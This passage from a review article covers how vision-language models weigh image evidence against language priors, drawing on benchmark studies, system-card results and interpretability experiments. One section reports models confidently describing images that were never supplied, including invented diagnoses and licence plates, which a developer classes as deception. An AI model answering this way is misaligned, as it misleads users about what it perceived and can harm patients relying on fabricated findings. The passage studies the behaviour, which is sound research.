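P(guess) ÷ [P(guess) + P(correct word)]

where both probabilities come from the model without the image, and the guess is the word it then prefers. A value of 0.99 means that it prefers its guess by 99 to 1.

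| Model | Final answer correct, value below 0.99 | Final answer correct, value 0.99 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 98.3% | 95.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 94.1% | 92.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.7% | 91.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 4B | 97.7% | 89.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 8B | 92.6% | 90.5% |

All five models did worse when the expectation was very strong, but the differences are small and some are based on few cases. The largest was for LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 4B, which made ten errors in 99 captions when the expectation was very strong and one in 43 when it was weaker. Across all five models, only about 7% of the captions went wrong after the model had answered every question about the evidence correctly.

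Fang and colleagues also changed the captions without changing what they describe. For example, in a caption about a girl smelling a mushroom, they changed a woman holding it "up to her" to a woman holding it "in front of her". They made 100 such pairs for each model and kept only rewordings that weakened the expectation while the answers about the evidence stayed correct. With the image unchanged, the new wording could change the word the model chose.

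This clearly shows that text can decide an answer even when the model appears to have the visual facts right. The researchers selected the pairs for this purpose, so the pairs do not measure how often it happens. Rewording also changes more than the strength of the expectation, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge, so another feature of the sentence may have contributed.

They also think language bias is getting harder to observe in stronger models when the conflict is simple. Counting seems to be an exception, given the results of Sonnet 5 and the largest open-weight models. But the two tests differ in how unusual their images are, since nobody has photographed a rabbit with four ears, while women playing soccer on a beach are just less expected than women playing volleyball there.

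### When the image wins and should not

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) found in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* that models did worse when a question asked for their general knowledge than when it asked about the picture. If models simply trusted their knowledge too much, the reverse should be true. The researchers used 469 pictures of everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked two questions about each. "What color is this strawberry here?" requires looking at the picture, while "What color is a strawberry usually?" has the same answer whatever the picture shows.

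The five open-weight models in the study, which have 3 to 10 billion parameters, answered the question about the picture with at least 86% accuracy when the colours were false, no more than 7.3 points lower than with the original colours. But the false colour misled them badly on the question about strawberries in general.

| Model | "Usually" question, normal colour shown | "Usually" question, false colour shown |
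|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 95.1% | 17.7% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 95.7% | 55.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 94.7% | 21.7% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 91.7% | 32.4% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 93.0% | 44.6% |

The models gave the right answer when the picture agreed with it. But when shown a blue strawberry and asked what color strawberries usually are, most models said blue most of the time. The larger model did better in both families tested at two sizes, but Lietzow and colleagues tested no model near the size of the leading commercial ones, which may answer such questions much better.

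Some models report a blue strawberry's colour correctly, while others count four legs on a five-legged puma. One likely reason is that a colour covers the whole object and can be recognised at once, whereas counting requires the model to find each part and keep track of the total. On this evidence, most current VLMs would probably identify a green banana as green.

The two failures also need opposite corrections. A method that gives the image more weight in every case might improve answers about the puma but worsen answers about the strawberry. A good model would need to determine from the question whether to answer from the picture or from general knowledge, and neither group of models did so reliably.

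### Answers about images that never arrived

*MIRAGE* used a benchmark called Phantom-0 to measure how often models answer questions about a missing image. The benchmark has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories, including X-rays, bird species, handwriting and floor plans. Every question refers to an image, as in "What is the license plate number shown?", but the models received only the text. GPT-5 judged whether each response mentioned that the image was missing or expressed doubt, and responses that did neither counted as missing-image answering.

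The frontier models in the study, from the GPT-5, Gemini and Claude families of late 2025, answered this way more than 60% of the time on average. Newer versions sometimes did so more often than older ones. The answers were specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas license plate and estimated the size of a crowd at exactly 98 people. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with the features a textbook would list. When three models were asked about the same missing astronomical picture, one answered Saturn, another Mars and the third the Moon.

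Small additions to the prompt made the problem worse. When the researchers told the models to base their statements on "the visual evidence in the data", most of the models answered 90–100% of the questions as if they had an image. Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" also raised the rates sharply. Both additions imply that an image is present, so the instructions arguably misled the models. But a program that passes questions to a model may well include such a line every time, even when the upload has failed.

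The main results come from the API, which other software uses to access a model. In the companies' own chat apps, the models noticed the missing image more often. The researchers took this as a sign that the apps have extra safeguards, but when they added the line about attachments, the apps failed at similar rates. A person who tries the experiment in a chat app may therefore see fewer failures than people using software built on the API.

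#### Invented diagnoses

The researchers tested what medical findings a model invents by asking Gemini 3 Pro to describe and give a final diagnosis for a skin mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology image. They made each request 200 times without providing an image. "Normal" and responses without a diagnosis were among the most frequent results, but diseases were more common overall. The diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

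This fits the point in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* that people tend to publish noteworthy images. But the experiment can't show how strong the skew is in ordinary use, because it covers a single model, each prompt stated that there was one attachment, and asking for a "final diagnosis" already suggests that there is something to diagnose. Not all invented findings lean towards disease, either. On a Phantom-0 question about a chest X-ray, GPT-5 reported no acute abnormality. Such false reassurance could harm a patient, as could a false alarm.

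#### Better scores when nobody mentions the missing image

Researchers who want a blind baseline often tell the model that there is no image and ask it to guess. *MIRAGE* compared this with leaving the image out without saying so, using GPT-5.1 and three multiple-choice benchmarks on microscopy, medicine and academic subjects. The questions were the same in both conditions, but in the first the prompt also said that the image had been removed and asked the model for its best guess and its reasons.

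Without the announcement, GPT-5.1 correctly answered about 44% of the microscopy questions, 44% of the medical ones and 48% of the academic ones. With it, accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. The academic benchmark covers 30 subjects, and the model did better without the announcement in 23 of them, worse in five and equally well in two.

This result is strange if answering without an image is simply a loss of caution, since the model had the same information in both conditions. The researchers hypothesize that a model proceeding as if it had an image can draw on hidden regularities in how people write benchmark questions, and that it stops using them when it deliberately reasons from the text. However, the comparison covers one model, and the announcement also asked for reasons, which might itself have affected the choice of answer. Whatever the cause, telling a model that the image is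 missing can make a blind baseline too low, which exaggerates how much a benchmark depends on vision.

### What developers found in their own tests

OpenAI tested several of its models by removing all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, and recording how often each model answered anyway. The o3 model answered 87% of the questions. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists this result under "deception", which OpenAI uses for responses that misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions.

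OpenAI trained GPT-5 not to answer as if it could see a missing image. It removed important content, including images, from requests and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do the task. The reasoning version of GPT-5 still answered this way 9% of the time, a rate which suggests that the behaviour is not inherent to VLMs.

The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2 four months later, reports results for two versions of the test. One has strict rules about the answer's format, such as outputting only an integer, and the other has lenient rules.

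| Model | Strict output rules | Lenient output rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 88.8% | 54% |

OpenAI attributes part of the rise to conflicting instructions. A model that may output only an integer has no permitted way to report that the chart is missing, and GPT-5.2 prioritized the format. This plausibly explains the difference between its strict and lenient scores, but not why the rate also rose by 20 points under lenient prompts, or why GPT-5.1 did equally well under both. The earlier 9% for GPT-5 may not be comparable, because the first system card does not separate strict from lenient prompts.

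Over the same period, OpenAI's estimate of the deception rate in real traffic fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2. A general measure of honesty can improve while a model becomes much worse at noticing a missing image. Requests with missing images are presumably a small part of the traffic, so they would hardly affect the overall rate.

Published results from 2026 are less direct. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that, in a test of health conversations, GPT-5.4 sought much less context than GPT-5.2, and that one of its main weaknesses was asking too little when information might be missing. This finding concerns missing information in general, but a model would need to ask the same kind of question if a scan were absent.

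Anthropic uses a broader test. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, it includes 500 prompts with a missing attachment or an unfilled placeholder and another 500 that request tools the model does not have. Because the missing material can be of any kind, the results cannot be compared with OpenAI's rates for charts. Neither company's test is much evidence about the other's models, and a common test that several developers ran on each new release would be more useful.

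### Why a visual description does not show that a model used an image

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they often describe the image as they do so. Even a detailed description is unreliable evidence that the model used the image, since models tested on Phantom-0 wrote such descriptions when no image was provided. *MIRAGE* reports no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions in reasoning written with an image and those written without one. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on radiology questions, and its explanations were comparable to those of multimodal models.

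This is possible because each token the model writes, whether in a description or an answer, depends on the question and the earlier text as well as on any image. After a question about a histology slide, "branching fibers" is a likely phrase whether or not the model has a slide. Once the model has written that phrase, "heart muscle" becomes the likely answer. The answer follows logically from the description, but the description came from the model's knowledge of such slides.

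*MIRAGE* reports that models without an image often did not mention the textual shortcuts available to them, and instead described a picture that supported their answer. A model may have chosen its answer from the wording of the question and then written a description to match. The finished text looks the same as it would if the model had written the description first and based its answer on it.

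A fluent description is weak evidence that a model used the image. Suppose, for illustration, that a model produces a fluent description 95% of the time when it uses the image and 80% of the time when it does not. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so by Bayes' rule, a reader who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model used the image should raise that estimate only to about 54%.

Details that the text could not have suggested are much better evidence. If a model reports a seven-character license plate and the photograph shows that plate, the model almost certainly read it from the photograph. The reader still has to check the detail against the image, because the invented Texas plate looked just as precise. Even a correct detail shows only that the model used that part of the image. The models Fang and colleagues tested sometimes had all the relevant facts right and still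 chose the word the caption suggested.

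## How the choice between image and expectation is made inside a model

In the caption tests by Fang and colleagues, models sometimes had all the visual facts right and still chose the word the text suggested. Researchers cannot tell how this happens from a model's answers alone. With open-weight models, they can also read the numbers the network computes between image and answer, change some of them and see whether the answer changes. Vankadaru and DuTell did this in November 2026 for the pirate with the eagle on his shoulder and for many similar conflicts.

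### The margin between the two answers

The language model inside a VLM is a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each image or text token has a position in the sequence and a vector that every layer updates. Attention heads, small units within the layers, copy information from one position to another. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position, called the answer position, into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

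Vankadaru and DuTell measure a model's preference as

margin = logit of the image's answer − logit of the prior's answer

For the pirate, the margin is the logit of "eagle" minus the logit of "parrot". If the logits are 12 and 10, the margin is 2, and the model gives "eagle" about seven times the probability of "parrot" (e² ≈ 7.4). A negative margin means that "parrot" is more probable.

The study covers eleven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, from eight architectures that differ mainly in how the image enters the language model. Fuyu, for example, has no visual encoder and receives image patches almost directly, while Llama-3.2 keeps the image out of the token sequence and brings it in through separate attention layers.

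The 2,320 conflicts came from existing collections of strange scenes, falsely coloured objects and objects with their usual sizes reversed. A conflict counted for a model only if the model gave the answer that matched the prior when it had no image. Most results are for 500 strange scenes from the WHOOPS-AHA collection, of which 391 to 425 met this condition, depending on the model.

The models followed the image in 64 to 82% of these conflicts, even though each would have answered differently without it. In the three LLaVA-family models, nearly all of the answers that followed the image disappeared when the researchers substituted a blank gray image, so those answers depended on what the picture showed.

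### How image clarity and prior strength combine

Vankadaru and DuTell blurred the images or added noise in graded amounts, then fitted this formula for each model:

log-odds that the image wins = a × clarity − b × prior strength + c

Clarity depends on the amount of blur or noise, and prior strength is how far the prior's answer leads when the model has no image. Both weights, a and b, were reliably positive in ten of the eleven models. In Gemma-3, the weight of the prior was less certain.

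Because the two terms add, blur should lower the image's log-odds by about the same amount whether the prior is strong or weak. The researchers detected no interaction in most of their tests. In the seven fits where they could control the image at a fixed input size, the strongest blur lowered the image's win rate by 20 to 48 points, whether the prior was weak, medium or strong. Clearer images also did better in three commercial models from 2026 (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon).

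The blur must still be there after the model's own preprocessing. Some models shrink every picture to 336 or 224 pixels across, which removes most of the blur from a large photograph. Clarity seemed to have almost no effect on three such models until the researchers blurred the images after shrinking them.

The two factors explain only 3 to 10% of the variation between items, measured as deviance (how badly a formula predicts wins and losses) on items not used to fit the formula. One likely reason is that the clarity term records only the amount of blur, which is the same for every picture. The same blur might leave a large eagle recognisable but erase a small wristwatch.

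Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, measured the evidence separately for each item and could predict models' preferences much better. Their conflicts were between an image and a text passage in the prompt. For example, the passage describes a gray sky and the photograph shows a blue one. They recorded the log-odds of "gray" against "blue" with the question alone, with the passage added and with the image added. The change that the passage makes is its evidence, e(T), and the change that the image makes is e(V). They then predicted the model's preference when it receives both:

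log-odds of the text's answer = prior + β(T) × e(T) + β(V) × e(V)

An ideal Bayesian observer that treats passage and image as independent evidence would set both weights to 1. Barua and colleagues instead fitted the weights to each model, so they call the models "biased".

They fitted the weights on examples with at most one source degraded and tested them on new examples with both degraded. The formula explained 80 to 86% of the variation in three of the four open models and 69% in the fourth. With both weights set to 1, it explained 48 to 72%. A rule that follows whichever source is more decisive explained even less, 45 to 61%, so the models seem to blend the two sources instead of choosing one.

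This distinguishes a model that follows the text because the text supplies more evidence from one that follows it because it gives text more weight. The passages supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the images when both were clean, since a passage states its answer outright. Suppose a passage contributes 4 points towards "gray" and a photograph 2 points towards "blue", and the model gives the passage a weight of 0.6 and the photograph a weight of 1. The weighted evidence is 2.4 for "gray" and 2 for "blue", so the model answers "gray" although it gives visual evidence more weight. Barua and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen3.5-4B, which gave the image more weight on all three datasets but still leaned towards the text on one of them.

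The two studies' figures are not directly comparable, because Barua and colleagues predicted a continuous score over inputs that ranged from clean to unreadable, which is easier than predicting individual wins and losses. They left conflicts between the image and a model's stored knowledge to future work. Their formula does not extend easily to such conflicts, because without a passage, the only score left to predict is the one they use to calculate the image's evidence. They would need an independent measure of that evidence.

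### Tracing the evidence through the layers

To find out where a model uses the image, Vankadaru and DuTell relied on activation patching, which transplants numbers from one run of a model into another. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original picture and record the margin, for example +2.
2. Run it on a grayscale copy, which contains less evidence, and save the vectors from every layer. The margin might now be +0.5.
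3. Run the original again, but in one group of layers overwrite the vectors at certain positions with the saved ones.
4. Compare the margins. If the margin falls to +0.5, the evidence that the grayscale copy lacks was at those positions in those layers. If it stays at +2, the evidence was somewhere else.

The researchers divided each network into eight groups of layers and patched either the image positions or the answer position. In the first group, patching the image positions reproduced the whole drop in the margin, and patching the answer position had no effect. In the late layers, this pattern was mostly reversed. A change like this has to occur in any model that uses the image, because the evidence starts at the image and must reach the position where the model computes its answer. The informative result is its depth, which was between 53 and 74% of the way through the network, or what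 would be layers 17 to 24 in a 32-layer model.

A different method gives similar depths. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, deleted all the image tokens from a model's upper layers and measured accuracy on problems that require written reasoning. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 layers, on a mathematics benchmark (WeMath) and a logic benchmark (LogicVista).

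| Image tokens deleted from | Depth of the cut | WeMath | LogicVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| no layers | – | 72.3 | 50.9 |
| the last 5 layers | 86% | 73.1 | 47.5 |
| the last 10 layers | 72% | 70.5 | 40.0 |
| the last 15 layers | 58% | 52.1 | 26.1 |

Cutting off the image at 58% of the model's depth lowers scores on both benchmarks by 20 points or more, which is consistent with much of the evidence not yet having left the image positions. A cut at 72% lowers the WeMath score by only about two points but the LogicVista score by 11, so harder visual problems may require the model to use the image in later layers too.

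Vankadaru and DuTell also repeated their patching on pictures that agreed with the prior. In all nine models they compared, the evidence reached the answer position at about the same depth as it did with conflicting pictures. They conclude that prior override occurs on the ordinary pathway for reading images, not in a separate mechanism active only in a conflict.

The path from the image to the answer position varies more between models. In Gemma-3, over half of the effect passed through the question's tokens, while in Fuyu almost none did. A method that changes the vectors at the question's positions might therefore work on one model and do nothing on another.

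### Removing the image's influence and restoring it

A model has hundreds of attention heads, which carry the evidence to the answer position. On half of the conflicts between image and expectation, Vankadaru and DuTell identified the 20 heads whose output most favoured the answer that matched the image. On the other half, they ablated these heads by replacing each head's output at the answer position with its average. This reversed 4 to 25% of the answers that had matched the image on seven of the eight architectures, compared with at most 6.5% for randomly chosen heads from the same layers. On the eighth, Gemma-3, it reversed only 1.8%.

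They then tried the opposite and tripled each head's deviation from its average. Across nine models, this produced the image-based answer on 12 to 33% of the scenes where the model had followed its prior, and it did better than amplifying random heads in eight of the nine. But the heads were specific to the collection used to choose them. On another set of conflicts, ViLP, amplifying them beat amplifying random heads in only five of the nine models. It also reversed more of the answers that had already followed the image than the researchers had set as acceptable.

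These percentages overstate how easy it is to restore the image's influence compared with removing it. Tripling a deviation changes a head's output by twice as much as removing it does, so amplification pushed harder towards the image than ablation pushed away from it. The amplification percentages are also out of a smaller total, because the prior won fewer conflicts than the image did. If the image won 300 of 400 conflicts, for example, ablation would reverse 12 to 75 of those 300 decisions, and amplification would recover 12 to 33 of the other 100.

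Edits to the picture show the asymmetry more clearly. As mentioned earlier, graying the eagle has a much larger effect than graying an equal area elsewhere.

| Change to the contradicting object | Effect |
|---|---|
| Blur it | Margin falls by 0.59 to 1.91 |
| Shrink it to half size | Margin falls by 0.60 to 1.08 |
| Enlarge it to one and a half times its size | Margin does not rise |
| Sharpen it or raise its contrast | No reliable rise in the image's win rate on any of nine models |
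| Crop the picture to it | Win rate falls on eight of nine models |
| Restore it in a heavily blurred picture | Win rate rises by 10 to 35 points on all nine models |

The last row shows that adding visual evidence can help when the picture lacks it. According to Vankadaru and DuTell, the evidence for an object in a clear picture already reaches the answer, so sharpening the object doesn't help.

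The arithmetic of the margin suggests another reason. Suppose the image contributes +3 to the margin and the prior −2, so the margin is +1 and the answer follows the image. Removing half of the image's contribution lowers the margin to −0.5, and the answer follows the prior. Now suppose the image contributes only +1 and the prior −3, for a margin of −2. If the 20 heads carry a third of the image's contribution, tripling their effect adds about 0.7, which still leaves the margin at about −1.3. Amplifying the heads moderately can reverse a close decision, but in many cases where the prior overrides the image, the margin may be too negative for this to work. If a head's deviation favours the prior on a particular picture, amplifying it will lower the margin further.

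The researchers specified 19 tests in advance. Only two succeeded on every model. Seven failed, including one of whether a sharper or higher-contrast object makes a model more likely to follow the image. Another seven gave mixed results, and the researchers could not complete the last three. Publishing the failures makes the study more credible, but its general account rests on the minority of tests that clearly succeeded.

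Some findings did not carry over to natural photographs. Vankadaru and DuTell tested the three LLaVA models on NaturalBench, which pairs each yes/no question with two photographs that call for different answers. The models lost 22 to 37 points of accuracy when the photograph contradicted the answer they gave without it. The decision could still be read from a layer a little past the middle of the network. But graying the object the question asked about no longer had more effect than graying everything else, and none of the tested corrections raised overall accuracy.

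The type of prior may explain the difference. On these questions, the answer without an image was mostly a default "yes" or "no" rather than one based on knowledge about the object, so there was no single contradicting object like the eagle. Many VQA-style questions are like this, so results from strange scenes may not apply to them.

### Attention heads that carry stored knowledge

Lietzow and colleagues published experiments in June 2026 that seem to show the opposite asymmetry. As an earlier section described, when they asked models what colour a strawberry usually is, the models often answered with the false colour in the picture. To study the mechanism, they kept only the pictures for which a model correctly answered both "blue" for the strawberry shown and "red" for strawberries usually.

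They then patched between the two runs. The picture was the same in both, so only the question differed. Replacing the output of one head at a time, they looked for heads that moved the answer towards "red" or "blue", and found that 2.5 to 4.8% of all heads had a strong effect. Ablating the group that promoted these changes had very unequal consequences:

- When the question was about strawberries usually, 68 to 96% of the correct answers changed to the colour in the picture.
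- When the question was about the strawberry in the picture, 0.8 to 7.5% of the answers changed to the usual colour.

Lietzow and colleagues conclude that models report the picture by default, and that answering from stored knowledge depends on a small set of attention heads that override this default. In Vankadaru and DuTell's experiments, ablating heads made models answer from the prior more often. The results are compatible because the researchers selected heads differently. Vankadaru and DuTell chose heads that write the answer matching the image, while Lietzow and colleagues chose heads that respond to the difference between "here" and "usually", some of which may carry out the instruction to ignore the picture. Without those heads, a model would answer both the "here" question and the "usually" question as if they were about the picture.

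Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and ran a check that kept the question the same and varied the picture. Ablating the heads selected this way changed 1.8 to 40.6% of the answers about the picture, which is closer to what Vankadaru and DuTell found. The claim that vision is the default therefore depends partly on the comparison used to find the heads. The claim also does not explain why a model counts four legs on a five-legged puma, since that question does not ask for the usual number.

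Both studies find that the decision forms at a similar depth in the network. In Lietzow and colleagues' experiments, most of it formed in a range of layers that began 52 to 76% of the way through. Within that range, they distinguish earlier attention heads, which control where information comes from, from later heads, which produce the answer. In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the earlier heads shift attention from the image to the text when the question is about general knowledge rather than the image. In PaliGemma, they attend to the image equally for both kinds of question but extract different information from it, so the amount of attention on an image does not show how much the answer depends on it.

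### Whether an overridden image was perceived

If a model answers "yellow" for a blue banana, the colour may have been lost before it reached the language model, or it may have arrived and been overridden by the prior. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, investigated this in ten models with up to 72 billion parameters. They showed each model images of a blue banana and a yellow one with the same question, and measured how far apart the resulting vectors were in the layers before the image's answer overtook the prior's. The distance was about the same whether the model then answered correctly or not. The average for correct answers was 0.8 to 1.2 times the average for wrong ones, depending on the model.

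A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's vectors, could identify the colour after a tenth of the layers. It did so almost as well for pictures the model later got wrong as for those it got right. The strength of this internal signal hardly predicted whether the model would answer correctly (0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

This is good evidence that the colour usually reaches the language model. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also report that the gap between the two answers' logits in the final layer predicts success, but this is little help in identifying the cause, because the final logits determine the answer.

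Their patching results also need careful interpretation. Replacing the vectors at every position with those from the yellow-banana run changed 60 to 84% of answers to the usual colour. A high rate was to be expected, because once every vector in a layer comes from that run, the remaining layers repeat it. Comparing image and text positions is more informative. Replacing the vectors at only the image positions had most or all of this effect, while replacing those at only the text positions changed at most 2% of answers.

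Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also found that patching only the last position changed 0 to 1% of answers, and concluded that this standard technique does not work for VLMs. But Lietzow and colleagues, and Vankadaru and DuTell, found large effects at that position. The difference is probably due to which layers were patched. On LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues chose their layers from a point about 40% of the way through the network, whereas Vankadaru and DuTell found that the evidence reaches the last position at 57 to 58%. A patch there at an earlier layer would remove nothing, because the evidence would not have arrived yet.

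A probe can also find information that the model does not take from the image. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was relative to another, and compared its accuracy when given the real picture to its accuracy when given a blank gray image. Guessing between the two possible directions would be right 50% of the time.

| Direction | Probe accuracy | Model's accuracy, real image | Model's accuracy, gray blank |
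|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 84.9% | 82.4% | 49.4% |
| Above or below | 94.1% | 58.5% | 59.6% |
| In front or behind | 77.2% | 31.4% | 45.1% |

The probe did best on "above or below", where the model's accuracy did not depend on the image. Amplifying the direction in the vectors that corresponds to "above or below" raised the model's accuracy by 21 points with the real image and by 19 points with the gray blank, so the gain is weak evidence of hidden visual knowledge. Liao and colleagues attribute the probe's success to the model's habit of answering "above". A constant habit cannot by itself explain the probe's 94% accuracy, so the probe may also have used the names of the objects. A lamp, for example, is more often above a table than below it.

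That objection does not apply to the distances that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues measured, because they asked the same question about the blue and the yellow banana. But their distances include any difference between the two pictures. Also, neither distances nor probes show that later layers could have used the information.

Behaviour provides some evidence that models can perceive an altered feature even when they answer incorrectly. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that 16 solved examples in the prompt raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B by 27.2 points on altered images but by only 2.9 on ordinary ones. A model that could not perceive the altered feature should not have improved this much. In small models, the gains were smaller and less concentrated on altered images, possibly because poor perception accounts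 for more of their errors.

### Training for longer reasoning

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models trained to reason at length about images against the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. The reasoning models did worse than the originals on five benchmarks that mainly test perception.

The type of training seemed to matter. Some developers used only reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, while others first trained the model to imitate written examples of reasoning. On four benchmarks, the original models did best, followed by those trained with only reinforcement learning, then those that had also imitated examples.

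On a separate benchmark that Liu and colleagues built, the 7-billion-parameter models trained only with reinforcement learning scored 60 to 63% on perception, while those that had also imitated examples scored 56 to 59%. The smaller models showed no such gap. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method, because the models also had different training data. Those that had imitated examples wrote longer answers to the perception questions, averaging 163 to 188 tokens, compared with 90 to 140 for those trained only with reinforcement learning.

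Liu and colleagues varied the length of reasoning within the same model, partly by adjusting its internal vectors. Accuracy rose with length at first and then fell, and the best length was shorter for perception than for mathematics. Vo and colleagues found a similar curve for counting, but it is weaker evidence that length itself affects accuracy, because it might only have reflected longer reasoning on harder questions. Leaving the reasoning empty also lowered accuracy, so the results do not support removing it altogether.

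*Look on Demand* (2026) proposes that if image tokens have little influence on a long reasoning text, the corrections that reach the visual side of the model during training come mainly from the language prior. Early VQA training may have weakened the signal from the image in a similar way.

### Whether use of the image fades as reasoning lengthens

Several studies have found that attention to the image declines as a model writes. In all eight models that Sammani and Deligiannis tested, it peaked in the first few dozen tokens and then fell. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) describes attention shifting from the image to the reasoning text in a Kimi model built for long reasoning. In *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026), the decline was steeper on mathematical problems than on finding differences between images. Attention to the image also fell, though more slowly, in *Remember-R1* (2026), a model trained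 to keep using the image.

Part of this decline is arithmetic. *Look on Demand* points out that the number of image tokens stays fixed while the text grows, and all tokens share the same total attention. Suppose a model attends equally to 256 image tokens and 100 text tokens. The image receives 72% of the attention. After 2,000 more tokens of reasoning, it receives 11%, even though the model still attends to every token equally.

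*Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) offers a different explanation, though both could apply at once. When the models it tested reasoned, their attention shifted to irrelevant parts of the image. Correct answers were associated with more attention to the relevant parts, but this is only a correlation. Difficult images might cause both scattered attention and errors.

Removing the image partway through an answer is a more direct test. Sammani and Deligiannis let a model write a certain number of tokens, deleted all image tokens, and then let the model continue. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-32B.

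| Image deleted after | WeMath | LogicVista | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 74.3 | 51.6 | 75.7 |
| 50 tokens | 67.6 | 27.9 | 74.2 |
| 100 tokens | 70.3 | 35.5 | 75.5 |
| 200 tokens | 73.6 | 46.0 | 75.6 |
| 300 tokens | 73.9 | 47.5 | 75.6 |

Sammani and Deligiannis conclude that deleting the image after about 200 tokens usually does little harm. In an earlier experiment that *GeoReason* (2026) cites, removing the image halfway through the reasoning lowered accuracy on difficult mathematical problems only from 43.1% to 40.9%. But removing the image after a set number of tokens is a weaker test than it appears, because many answers had already ended by then. On HallusionBench, very few answers seem to have been long enough for a 200-token cut to take effect. On LogicVista, the same model still lost four points when the image was removed after 300 tokens.

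The later reasoning may still use what was in the picture, which is consistent with these results. By the time the image disappears, the model has usually written down some of its content, and the vectors at the text positions can hold more, so the model can continue without looking at the image again. The risk is that it copied something wrongly, or filled it in from the prior, and does not check.

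*Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) tested this kind of checking by replacing the image partway through the reasoning. On questions that tested whether it used the new image, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking scored 88.8% with none of its earlier reasoning in the context and 34.1% with all of it. Images do not normally change during a conversation, so some reliance on earlier reasoning is reasonable. But the model could clearly read the new image when that reasoning was removed, and an explicit intervention from outside could also restore this ability. A model that relies on its own text in this way would be unlikely to notice that its first description of an image was wrong.

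## Corrections for current models and whether they work through the image

HINT and SCR raised VQA scores as much with random image regions as with the right ones. A correction for a current model could also raise its score without helping it use the image better, for example by changing how often it answers "yes". Researchers have run negative controls on several of these corrections.

### Subtracting the answer to a distorted image

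Contrastive decoding needs no training. For every token, it runs the model once with the real image and once with a distorted one, then combines the two logits:

corrected logit = (1 + α) × logit with the real image − α × logit with the distorted image

The number α sets the strength of the correction. When the image is distorted, the model has little to go on except its prior, so subtracting this output should remove the prior's contribution. Counterfactual VQA used the same idea. Suppose the photograph shows a green banana and α is 1:

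| | Real image | Distorted image | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Green | 1.8 | 0.6 | 3.0 |

Without the correction, the model answers "yellow". With it, the model answers "green", whose logit is now 3.0 against 1.8 for yellow. The correction works here because the distortion lowered the logit for green by 1.2 and raised the one for yellow by 0.2. *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the correction helps only if the distortion lowers the right answer's logit more than the wrong one's. If the distortion had also lowered yellow by 1.2, the correction would have raised both logits equally and the answer would still be "yellow".

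The best-known contrastive decoding method, visual contrastive decoding (VCD), adds noise to the image. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction instead, and self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the image tokens that receive the least attention. All three also apply a plausibility rule, which discards any token whose probability is less than a set fraction, often a tenth, of the most probable token's.

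Much of the evidence for these methods comes from POPE, a benchmark of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The correct answer is "yes" for half of the questions. On one difficult subset, *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) reports that VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 75.1% to 76.1%. The share of present objects that the model found rose from 79% to 89%, but the share of its "yes" answers that were correct fell from 73% to 71%. These figures imply that the share of questions it answered "yes" rose from about 54% to about 63%.

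#### Gains from saying "yes" more often

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) showed that this shift towards "yes" largely determines whether VCD helps. On a POPE subset where LLaVA-1.5-7B said "yes" too rarely, VCD raised the share of "yes" answers from 39.2% to 46.4% and accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another subset, where the model already said "yes" 54.0% of the time, VCD raised that share to 63.3% and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. VCD favours "yes" because it subtracts the logits from noisy images, which make the model answer "no" more often.

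Two sham methods had the same effect. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. On the first subset, LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 86.7% without any correction, 89.2% with VCD, 90.2% with the added sentence and 90.0% with switching close answers to "yes".

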